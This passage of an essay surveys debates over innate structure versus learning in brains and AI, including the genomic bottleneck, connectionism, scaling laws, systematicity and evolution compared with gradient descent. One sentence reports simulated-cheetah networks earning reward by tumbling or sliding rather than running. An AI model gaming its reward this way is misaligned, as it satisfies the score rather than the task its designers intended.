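So selection, like learning, needs a bias to succeed, but the theorem gives no reason to think the bias must be specific to objects, planning or grammar.

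### One bias for many tasks

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a single general bias can serve many tasks. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost no possible data can be compressed much. For a long string of bits generated by coin tosses, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter can produce it is below 1 in 500,000. The no free lunch theorem's average over all possible problems therefore consists almost entirely of problems with no pattern to find. Real datasets compress by far more than 20 bits, so a learner that prefers simple solutions can do well on many of the problems that people and animals meet.

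To test this, they used convolutional networks, whose wiring suits images because it detects the same local patterns everywhere in a picture. They turned each row of data tables on topics such as airline delays into a small image, with one pixel per column, and trained the networks to classify the rows. Neighbouring columns in a table have no special relationship, so the wiring was badly matched to the task, but the networks still did well. A mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of their solutions came close to their actual error.

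Language models showed a similar preference for simplicity. GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that short formulas could generate. Untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced simple repeating sequences much more often than chance, and training strengthened this tendency. Some of the bias therefore comes from the architecture and the usual way of initializing the weights.

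Wolpert replies that appeals to algorithmic complexity do not refute the theorem, since they just assume a particular distribution of problems. Ebtekar and colleagues add that simplicity depends on the description language, and that any preference is a preference for simplicity in some language. Both points are correct, but they concern whether we can justify the bias from first principles, and Goldblum and colleagues need only the empirical claim that the bias works on many real problems. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) makes a technical point that fits this claim, about another version of the theorem in which every learner fails on some problem that a different learner could solve. The worst case in that version has inputs spread evenly over all possibilities, and the result no longer holds in its original form if we know that real inputs are far from even.

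*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* raises a more practical worry. It suggests that data may suit a simplicity bias partly because people have selected, classified and standardised them. An animal's sensory data aren't prepared in this way, so a bias that works on curated datasets might be less adequate for a squirrel. The experiments with tables and sequences don't settle whether it is.

### What a genome can hold

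Zador's most original argument concerns the size of the genome. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits, which gives 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes. He assumes that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in total. Specifying which of the 10¹¹ neurons a synapse connects to takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so listing every connection takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

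Dividing the second total by the first gives about 620,000. Zador wrote that the genome is "at least six orders of magnitude too small", but his figures give slightly less than six. He did say that neurons have *more than* 10³ synapses, and with 10⁴ each the ratio would rise to about six million. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, puts the gap for the human cortex at five to six orders of magnitude. At any of these ratios, the genome could list only a tiny fraction of the connections, even if it did nothing except describe wiring.

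In animals with very small brains, the genome has room to specify every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection between them would need about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

For humans, the calculation rules out an extreme form of nativism, in which genes specify each connection separately. But it assumes an arbitrary wiring diagram, and brains repeat many patterns, so it doesn't establish the empiricist conclusion that experience must supply most of the details. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Genes can also give cells surface markers that guide growing fibres to their targets, or repeat one circuit many times across the cortex.

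Rules for learning take up little space as well. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that can be defined in 280 characters of code, leaving its weights to be set by training. An inherited preference can be described just as briefly. According to Dupoux and colleagues, infants' early preference for faces is really a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. A child who looks at such shapes will see many faces and can learn the rest from them.

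The same arithmetic is therefore consistent with either a genome full of compressed, specific knowledge or one that contains little more than a good learning rule. Zador calls the limit a genomic bottleneck and suspects it is useful, because it forces evolution toward wiring rules that work in many situations. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, so human genomes could have been bigger.

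### Passing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues tested this idea with two artificial networks. One, the p-network (for "phenotype"), performs a task. The other, the g-network (for "genome"), is much smaller and generates the first one's weights. Each unit in the p-network has a label made of 0s and 1s. The g-network takes the labels of two units as its input, and its output is the weight of the connection between them. The procedure is as follows:

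1. Give the p-network random weights and train it briefly on its task.
2. Train the g-network to predict each of the resulting weights from the two units' labels. It has too few parameters to memorise them all, so it has to find regularities.
3. Use the g-network to generate a complete set of weights, and make these the p-network's new starting weights.
4. Train the p-network briefly again and repeat the cycle, 500 times in the image experiments.

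In deeper networks, the researchers phased in the generated weights because an untrained g-network produced p-networks that could not learn. At the end, they generated a new p-network and measured its accuracy before it had any training. Both image tasks below have ten categories, so chance accuracy is 10%.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Ordinary network after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
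| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

In the first row, the researchers generated a network with 636,010 parameters from 1,973 numbers. When they shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the network's ability depended on the arrangement of the weights, not just their typical sizes. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well from the start as a trained one.

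The benefits for learning something new were mixed. Starting weights compressed from a network trained on handwritten digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. Those compressed from a network trained on colour photographs helped with photographs of house numbers, and worked as well as copying all the trained weights directly, with 92 times fewer numbers. When only the first layer came from the earlier task, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for direct copying. The last two layers were too specific to the old task, and starting with them was worse than starting with random weights.

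The bottleneck also made bad solutions less common. Networks trained without it often made a simulated cheetah tumble forward on its head or slide along on its back, which earned plenty of reward. Compressed networks used more conventional gaits. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed ones adapted much faster.

These results show that a small genome could give a much larger network useful abilities before it has any experience, which removes an objection to nativism. But inherited structure was not necessary for these tasks, since the ordinary networks in the same experiments started with random weights and reached 98% and 89% by training alone. It also did not speed up learning on the original photographs. The compressed network started at a higher level, then improved at the same rate as a network that had reached that level from scratch.

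The experiments provide little evidence about evolution either. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent and wrote what the p-network had learned back into its genome. They acknowledge that this resembles Lamarck's inheritance of acquired characteristics and is biologically unrealistic, although they think its overall effect is similar to Darwinian evolution's. Their compression ratios are also far below the gap of five to six orders of magnitude in the human cortex. In principle, the method could reach higher ratios with larger networks, because the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of units.

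Shuvaev and colleagues base their case for a biological advantage on a separate, very simple model, in which an organism's chance of surviving each step rises with its accuracy. Within several dozen generations, organisms that started with high accuracy replaced those that had to learn everything. The model explains why innate ability would help, but not why mammals such as humans stay helpless for so long.

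### An evolutionary loop for AI

Zador had questioned the faith that LeCun and other researchers placed in unlabelled data. In 2026 LeCun, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik cited Zador for the claim that no organism starts with a randomly initialised network, and proposed to build AI systems accordingly.

Dupoux and colleagues object that current AI models learn essentially nothing after they are deployed. People choose a model's data, decide when to switch from one kind of training to another, and build a new model when the old one no longer fits. The researchers want a machine that does this for itself. It would have a System A that learns by observing, a System B that learns by acting, and a System M that decides when to use each and what to learn from.

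The difficulty is getting the three systems started. System A needs System B's actions to provide informative data, while System B needs System A to learn good representations of the world. System M relies on signals from both, such as their uncertainty. If all three begin at random, none can provide what the others need.

Dupoux and colleagues' solution uses two loops. A set of parameters φ acts as a genome and determines the initial state of all three systems. In the inner loop, which represents a lifetime, A and B learn from the environment while M stays fixed. At the end, a fitness function written by engineers scores the whole life. The outer loop, which represents evolution, changes φ to improve that score, and a new life begins. M is therefore entirely inherited, including its rules for when to explore, plan and act. The researchers admit that a fixed M may seem extreme, since people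 pick up learning strategies at school, but they argue that a fixed controller could still support learning from teachers and from imagination.

This is a blueprint, and they report no experiments with it. It would also take a lot of computation, because each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point. They expect it to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points of its own. They think fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is probably decades away.

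Their proposal is about learning the way animals do, which is a narrower goal than cognition in general. A language model can acquire grammar without learning the way animals do. They allow the outer loop to use gradients, so it doesn't have to resemble evolution closely. They recognise that appealing to evolution moves the problem of getting started from the individual to the species. They tentatively suggest that early animals managed with simple links between sensing and moving, in environments that demanded little learning, and that larger brains followed as some of those environments became more complex.

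## The case that a general network and enough data suffice

Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and colleagues point out in *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is 'Innate'?* (1998) that everyone from strict Chomskyans to thorough empiricists accepts that genes and environment both contribute to development. They wrote as connectionists, who explain cognition with networks of simple units whose connections change with experience. Connectionists think evolution supplied a brain that learns well, but doubt that it also supplied knowledge of grammar, objects or other minds.

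Their best-known early example concerns the past tense of English verbs. Speakers add "-ed" to verbs they have never heard before, which suggests that they follow a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) described a network that had no such rule. Weighted connections ran from units representing the sound of a verb's stem to units representing the sound of its past tense. After each verb, the training procedure compared the network's output with the correct form. It then strengthened the connections from active input units to output units that were wrongly off, and weakened the connections from active input units to those that were wrongly on.

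The network was trained on ten very common verbs, most of them irregular, and then on several hundred more, most of them regular. At first it produced forms such as "came" correctly. When the regular verbs were added, it began to make errors such as "comed", but it later recovered. Children go through a similar sequence, which psychologists had explained as a switch from memorising words to applying a rule. The network made no such switch, since training continued to make the same small adjustments throughout.

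This shows that rule-like behaviour doesn't require a stored rule. It is weaker evidence about children, because the sudden addition of so many regular verbs helped cause the errors, and the designers also chose how to represent the sounds.

### Emergence and innate constraints

Connectionists often say that knowledge *emerges* through learning, meaning that it arises from an interaction and is not present in any of the ingredients. Bates, Elman and colleagues compare this to a soap bubble in *Innateness and Emergentism* (1998). The bubble is round because a sphere encloses a given volume with the least surface, and nothing in the soap or water describes a sphere. They think grammar may be similar. There may be only a few workable ways to turn meanings into speech, because meanings vary in many ways at once, speech is a narrow channel, and memory is limited. Pinker and Bloom used the same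 problem to argue that natural selection shaped grammar. Bates and colleagues reply that learners could arrive at the solutions without genes that specify them.

The analogy shows that this is possible, but nobody has shown that learning guarantees grammar the way physics guarantees the sphere. Bates and colleagues admit that such metaphors are no substitute for a theory of cognition, which they hoped neural networks would provide.

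The fullest statement of the position is a book by the same group. Elman, Bates and colleagues (1996), in *Rethinking Innateness*, distinguish three ways in which genes could constrain what a brain learns:

| Innate constraint on | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | Fine-grained connections between cortical neurons | The values of the weights |
| Architecture | Types of neuron, layers, pathways between regions | Types of unit, number of layers, feedback connections, learning rule |
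| Timing | When cells divide and when synapses grow or disappear | The order in which data arrive, changes in the learning rate |

They define knowledge as a specific pattern of connections, so only a constraint on representations would make knowledge itself innate. The other two kinds of constraint can make some knowledge very likely to develop without containing it. In their model of imprinting, the process by which a chick becomes attached to an object it sees early in life, one system roughly biases what the chick looks at, and a separate system then learns the particular object.

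Elman and colleagues think that innate knowledge in this sense is rare or absent in higher cognition, mainly because the developing cortex is so flexible. Bates and colleagues summarise the evidence for this flexibility. When researchers redirected signals from an animal's eyes to its auditory cortex, that area developed a map of the visual field. Pieces of cortex moved from one area to another developed representations suited to their new inputs. Children who suffer damage to the left hemisphere in infancy usually acquire language within the normal range, although the same damage in an adult can destroy language permanently. Damage to the left temporal region slows children's speech at first, but by the time the children were seven, researchers could no longer detect a difference.

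These findings are strong evidence against a grammar circuit fixed in one place. They don't rule out all specific inherited structure, since the right hemisphere might have useful structure of its own. Bates and colleagues also argued that the genome is too small to specify the cortex's connections, but their calculation, like Zador's, is weak because short rules can generate many connections.

Elman and colleagues disagree with Spelke partly over what the word "innate" means. If architecture and activity before birth were enough to make a system work the first time an infant needs it, Spelke would call it innate, while Elman and colleagues would say its knowledge had developed. The disagreement is also substantive, because Elman and colleagues expect most of the machinery to be general. But they reject the blank slate outright and credit evolution with the brain's architecture and the timing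 of its growth.

### A cortex that evolved to learn

Quartz and Sejnowski (1997) argue in *The neural basis of cognitive development* that the mammalian neocortex evolved towards greater flexibility, rather than mainly accumulating specialised circuits. In what they call constructive learning, activity that originates in the environment guides the growth of neurons' branches and connections. On this account, when a child meets a new kind of problem, the child's neural network grows in response, as well as adjusting its existing connections.

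Classical proofs about what can be learned from given data assume that the learner's structure is fixed. Quartz and Sejnowski reply that such proofs need not apply to a learner whose structure changes as it learns.

They also reject the idea that the brain develops mainly by producing too many connections and removing the useless ones. In the prefrontal cortex of macaques, synapse density peaks at about two months and does not start to fall until puberty, so pruning comes too late to explain most of the cognitive development before then. Their alternative still relies on evolution to supply the mechanisms of growth and a general architecture that constrains them.

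In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised in January 2026), Steven Byrnes divides the brain more sharply. He proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up about 90% of its volume, learn from scratch, meaning that their output is initially no more useful to the animal than chance and improves only through learning within its lifetime. He attributes any useful behaviour in a newborn to the brainstem and hypothalamus, which do not learn from scratch. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

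This division lets Byrnes accept most of Zador's examples of innate behaviour. He also points out that an animal can learn an innate behaviour from scratch. Suppose a bird's brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. A learning system could find the right movements by trial and error, and every bird of the species would end up with much the same song.

The evidence from infants is hard to interpret. A three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn, so an ability at that age may not be innate. If a newborn has an ability, researchers still need to find out whether the cortex or the brainstem produces it. Byrnes's main positive argument is that the cortex looks fairly uniform, although different parts handle vision, movement and language. One learning algorithm receiving different inputs would explain this.

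Byrnes credits evolution with the learning algorithm, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns. He says a cortex with 50,000 different innate learning algorithms would still learn from scratch by his definition, though he doubts ours is like that. The definition rules out useful output before learning but allows a great deal of specific inherited structure, so a cortex that learns from scratch need not start as a general network.

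### Direct fit

None of this explains why a general learner would end up with anything better than a store of past examples. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) think that with enough examples, something close to a store is often good enough. They argue that brains and artificial networks adjust a huge number of parameters (mostly connection weights) until their behaviour fits the world, and need not discover the rules behind what they observe. They call this direct fit and compare it to evolution, which produces wings without a theory of flight.

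Their argument depends on the difference between interpolation (predicting within the range of past experience) and extrapolation (predicting outside it). They trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range as well as the sine formula did, but it failed on points beyond the range, out to −15 and 15.

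They then changed the task so that the data followed the sine wave only in the original range and an arbitrary wiggly line on either side. After training on 30,000 points from across this wider range, the same network predicted new points throughout it, while the sine formula would have failed outside the original range. A learner with wide enough experience rarely has to extrapolate, and in a complicated world there may be no simple rule for it to find.

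Direct fit needs more than size. Hasson and colleagues list five requirements:

- The world must have structure.
- The learner must sample it densely and widely.
- The network must have enough parameters to represent it.
- Training must pursue a suitable objective.
- Something must discourage wild solutions that happen to fit the data.

In a well-known experiment, a large network memorised a set of images with randomly shuffled labels almost perfectly but did badly on new images. When trained on the correct labels, the same network also learned the training set almost perfectly, and it classified new images well. Interpolation works only if similar cases tend to have similar answers. That assumption is an inductive bias, so direct fit doesn't escape the no-free-lunch theorem.

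Network size also matters. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) reports simulations in which the smallest networks largely failed to learn shapes from the visual experience of newborn chicks, while larger networks with the same general design succeeded.

Hasson and colleagues say that no brain is a blank slate. Evolution shapes the body and the senses, the architecture of neural circuits, and the balance between fixed wiring and learning. It has even set some connections in advance, as in the retina. But they deny that people also need innate rules about grammar or objects, arguing that experience is rich enough to supply them.

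*From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (2020) objects that direct fit on isolated tasks does not produce general intelligence. A frog is very well fitted to catching flies, but it relies on simple responses and does not need a detailed model of its world. The objection is a good one against training on narrow tasks, but it is weaker against training to predict text, because that single objective covers arithmetic, history, computer code and conversation.

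### The bitter lesson and scaling laws

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, made a historical argument for general methods in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers had tried to build in their own understanding of the problem. This helped at first, but progress slowed, and methods that relied on large amounts of search or learning overtook this approach as computing became cheaper. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, depended on massive search. Sutton concluded that engineers should build in ways of making discoveries rather than what people have already discovered.

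This lesson is about where to direct research effort when computing power keeps growing. It may not apply to brains, because an animal has limited energy and has to survive while it learns. Researchers also disagree about whether language models are an example of the lesson, given how much they depend on human text.

Scaling laws make part of the case quantitative. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as its size, its data and the computation spent on training increase. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022:

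*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents α and β at about 0.34 and 0.28. Ten times as many parameters therefore cuts the middle term by about 54%, and ten times as much data cuts the last term by about 48%. A bigger network can't make up for a shortage of data indefinitely, because adding parameters doesn't reduce the last term.

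Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must train on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Their model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, did better than a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, for a similar amount of computation.

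Scaling laws describe average prediction error. They don't predict when a model will be able to plan or prove theorems, and each applies to a particular family of architectures. They are good evidence that scale improves a suitable network, but they don't show that any network would suffice.

### The systematicity objection

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that connectionist networks have the wrong kind of structure for thought. Their argument runs as follows:

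1. The ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity.
2. Systematicity is too widespread to be a coincidence, so a theory of the mind should explain why it holds.
3. We can explain it if thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. The two thoughts about John and Mary then have the same parts in different positions.
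4. Connectionist networks have units that excite or inhibit one another, but their representations have no parts of this kind. Someone could easily wire up a network that represents John loving Mary and has no way to represent Mary loving John.
5. If a network does have the right parts and arrangements, it merely implements a symbol system, and the symbol system is what explains the thinking.

They concluded that connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or tells us only how a symbol system might run on neurons.

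These premises don't require the structure to be innate. A network that acquired it through training would support Fodor and Pylyshyn's view of thought, but count against the claim that such structure must precede learning. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted, however, that training could supply it. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) quotes their complaint that connectionism treats learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling". He thinks recent AI has shown such modelling to be far more powerful than they expected.

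The main difficulty for a network is keeping track of positions. It represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers for the activity of many units. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1). Adding the vectors gives (4, 3) whether the cats chase the dogs or the dogs chase the cats.

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution that gives each position a vector too, such as (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. The method multiplies each number in a word's vector by each number in its position's vector, which produces a grid for each word, and then adds the grids. The total has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) when the cats do the chasing, and (3, 1) and (1, 2) when the dogs do, so the same words now produce different totals depending on their positions.

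McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn something like this by themselves. They fitted a formula of Smolensky's type to a network's internal vectors, replaced the vectors with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. Small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved letters still answered correctly at least 97% of the time on average, across four architectures.

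They then studied GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, its accuracy with the replacement vectors stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy. They also edited its representations. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" in the object's position and added the vector for "polite" in the subject's position. The model then behaved as if the economists had been polite. Edits that moved an adjective in this way worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90%.

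In most tests, the formula also worked for words in positions that the researchers had left out when fitting it. This suggests that the networks combine words and positions systematically, rather than using a separate code for each pair. Nobody had built such a scheme into them, so the general claim that networks lack parts and arrangements is no longer tenable.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. They chose the possible positions by hand and used narrow, artificial tasks. The fit is approximate, and it describes the finished vectors without explaining how the network computes them or how training produced them. The structure may also depend on training data from people who already use symbols, and language models receive far more language than children do.

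The most awkward problem is that networks still often handle new combinations badly. Some networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic representations only for combinations in their training data. If so, training can produce the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted without guaranteeing the systematicity that this structure was supposed to explain.

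Their charge that networks merely implement a symbol system also looks weaker. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models a task in which people learn a made-up word from examples, with a hidden rule such as "blue or small, but not both". The language models matched people's responses at least as well as the best symbolic models, which had logical operators built in. But the language models made different predictions about which rules people learn, so they were probably not just running the symbolic model in another form. McCoy and colleagues likewise think that networks only approximate symbol systems, and that the differences may help networks deal with the less tidy parts of language.

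### What general networks can do now

Mathematics and logic are no longer out of reach for artificial networks, though in 2020 they seemed to Hasson and colleagues to be beyond direct fit. As Rothschild notes, these networks now solve Math Olympiad problems, beat people at chess and Go, and write poetry, though they still fail in ways that people do not.

The systems behind these results are general but structured. Rothschild stresses that deep learning's successes depend on architectures far beyond anything earlier theorists of learning by association imagined. One example is attention, the mechanism that gives the transformer direct access to earlier tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers made better use of long passages than the LSTM, an older design that carries information forward one step at a time. Attention is useful for grammar, code and proofs, but has no built-in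 knowledge of any of them.

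## The case that training is itself selection

Researchers built no knowledge of grammar into the transformer, but they kept attention in its design because networks that had it made better predictions. Gradient descent then moved the weights towards lower loss. Some people conclude that the argument between Zador and the connectionists is partly about where selection happens. Most of it happened in earlier generations for animals, while for a language model it happens during training and in the laboratory that designs the training.

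In 1950, Turing compared the process of developing a learning machine to evolution. He proposed to build a "child machine", teach it, see how well it learned and then try another. He matched the machine's structure with hereditary material, changes to that structure with mutations, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

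That comparison is about engineers who design a series of learners. Later in the same paper, though, Turing also described learning within one machine as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. He thought the search should be partly random, as it is in evolution. He also noticed that when a pupil is taught only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of them. For example, a child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it.

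Zador made a similar comparison about modern networks. He suggested that training on examples with correct answers, usually called "supervised learning", could just as accurately, or inaccurately, be called "supervised evolution". A network that starts with random weights has to extract from its training data both what an animal inherits and what the animal learns. The equivalent data for an animal includes the lives of its ancestors, and Zador put their number at countless quadrillions. This weakens his own contrast between a network's ten million labelled examples and a child's first year, since the child did not start from nothing.

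### Evolution and gradient descent compared

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, through mutation and recombination | The weights of one network, with no rival versions |
| What gets a score | A whole life, by the number of offspring | Each batch of predictions, by its error |
| What stays | The genes of animals that bred | All the adjusted weights |
| What passes on | A genome, about 0.75 gigabytes in humans | The full set of weights, about 140 gigabytes for 70 billion of them |

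Under natural selection, a variant has to exist before it can succeed or fail. Gradient descent calculates the effect of a small change to each weight without making the change. For a network with N weights, predicting one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, and finding the slope of the loss for every weight takes about 4N more. Testing a change to each of 70 billion weights separately would take 70 billion predictions. Turing wanted his experimenter to trace a weakness to its cause, and gradient descent in effect automates this.

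By contrast, the number of offspring an animal leaves provides a few bits of information about its entire genome and doesn't show which genes helped it reproduce.

The two processes are more alike at the level of a whole population. In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande showed that, under simplifying assumptions, a population's average traits change in each generation by

*Δz = Gβ*

Here z lists the average traits, β is the slope of the logarithm of average fitness with respect to each trait, and G describes the heritable variation in the population. Selection moves the average traits toward higher fitness much as gradient descent moves a network's weights toward lower loss, with G in place of the step size η. But a population can't move in a direction in which its members do not vary, while gradient descent can change any weight that affects the loss.

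The resemblance therefore lies in the overall movement towards a better score.

### How learning can guide evolution

Evolution and learning can also work together, with learning taking place inside evolution. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated 1,000 organisms that each needed all 20 connections set correctly, with one gene for each connection. Each gene had a 1/4 chance of setting its connection correctly, a 1/4 chance of setting it incorrectly, and a 1/2 chance of leaving it open to learning.

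Learning could change only the open connections, so one wrong gene made success impossible. The chance of having no wrong genes was (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%, so only about three organisms in the first generation could succeed.

An organism's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to 1 + 19n/1000, where n is how many of its 1,000 tries it had left when it succeeded. The formula gives these average scores:

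| Organism | Score |
|---|---|
| Any wrong gene | 1 |
| No wrong genes, ten open | 7.9 |
| No wrong genes, five open | 19.4 |
| All 20 genes right | 20 |

Without learning, every organism except the perfect one would score 1, so ten correct genes would be no better than none. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. The organisms never passed on their guessed settings, so an open gene stayed open in the offspring.

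The scores also show why the pressure towards innate settings fades. Having five connections left to learn lowers an organism's score by only 3%, and many genes in the simulation stayed open to learning. Fontanari and Santos (2017) therefore argue in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that the simulation showed how easily selection favours an ability to learn, not that learned behaviour becomes innate.

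*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, a 1990 follow-up, notes that the organisms were searching at random and not really learning. Evolution worked here because organisms got partial credit for being close to the answer. A language model's loss gives partial credit too, since it falls a little whenever the model gives the correct token a slightly higher probability. A score that rewards near misses may matter more for reaching a difficult target than whether the search process is biological.

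### Karpathy and Sutton on pretraining

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, applied the comparison to language models in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), where he called pretraining "our crappy evolution". His example was a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. A reinforcement learning program, which learns from rewards, typically begins with random actions, but a zebra that began by twitching its muscles at random would make little progress. Evolution gave the zebra a good starting point through its DNA.

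Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet. Karpathy thinks this gives the network's billions of weights a starting point from which reinforcement learning can make progress.

He was responding to Richard Sutton, who had rejected this defence of pretraining a few days earlier. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a useful prior, or initial set of beliefs, for later learning from experience. Sutton replied that a prior has to be a belief about something the learner can later check. He argued that a model trained on text learns what a person would say and gets no feedback in ordinary conversation on what it should have said. He added that animals never learn from examples of correct behaviour, since nobody shows an infant how to move its eyes.

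Karpathy agrees with Sutton about animals, but he compares pretraining with evolution, while Sutton compares it with childhood. Karpathy's analogy therefore isn't undermined by the fact that children aren't trained on examples of correct behaviour. It is still weak in one way, because evolution doesn't show animals correct behaviour either. Pretraining and evolution both provide a starting point for further learning, but they are much less alike in how they produce it.

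Sutton's argument about priors seems too strong. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after further training by reward. Because a proof is right or wrong, those models could check what they had learned from text, which had evidently helped them. Sutton answered that mathematics is a matter of computation, while the physical world has to be learned from how it responds. His answer limits what the example shows, but in giving it he also concedes that imitation can supply a useful prior where there is something to check it against. Patel later argued that models of people can also help a system learn a true model of the world.

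In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel also raised an objection with Karpathy, suggesting that evolution gives an animal a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining gives the network both facts and general procedures, including in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. He suspects that the facts may even hinder the network, and would like to remove some of them and keep the procedures.

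Patel and Karpathy also discussed how differently a model stores its training text and the text in a prompt. Patel calculated that Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, can store only about 0.07 bits per training token in its weights. Its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token in a prompt. Karpathy described the knowledge in the weights as a hazy recollection of the training text. So pretraining has a bottleneck too, though a human genome can hold less than a hundredth as much information as those weights.

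Sutton's position in 2026 is closer to Karpathy's than their original exchange suggests. In a May lecture reported by MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), he called language models both an example and a counterexample of his bitter lesson. They use enormous computation but also depend on human knowledge, and he said we would have to see whether something else supersedes them. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", although in practice they had been enemies. Javed, who co-founded a company with Sutton, accepted any amount of pretraining as long as the weights can keep changing afterwards.

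Their plan also involves more selection than ordinary training does. Sutton argued that random initial weights give a network variety only at the start, and that training uses this variety up. His group's continual backprop algorithm keeps adding units with new random weights and tests their usefulness through gradient descent. This is closer to evolution because it keeps producing new variants to test, but successful units leave no offspring, so it is still selection only in the wide sense.

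### What each generation loses

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks comparisons with evolution are more misleading than helpful. He wrote *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) in reply to people who expect AI systems to become suddenly and dramatically more capable, as humans did after a long period of slow biological change.

Pope's explanation of the human case is that almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, because only its genes carry over to the next generation. Human culture was a way around this, because people could pass on some of what they had learned to their children.

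Pope illustrated the scale of the effect with rough numbers. A brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives in culture, and each update adds at least as much information as one generation of genetic change, culture would still accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Nobody has measured how much information a brain update adds compared with a generation of selection.

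Training has no such loss to recover from, because each step of gradient descent starts with the weights the last one produced. This is a serious objection to using evolution to forecast how AI will develop, but a weaker one to the claim that some selective process must act, since a process that keeps more of its gains can still be selective.

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation also suggests that individual learning can influence evolution even when offspring don't inherit what was learned. Organisms did not pass on their guesses, but how quickly they guessed correctly affected which genes the next generation received.

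Pope acknowledges that companies train each new model from scratch and discard the old weights. He thinks they lose little by this, because each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. The method for making a model does carry over to the next one: the architecture, the training procedure and the choice of data.

### Researchers' choices

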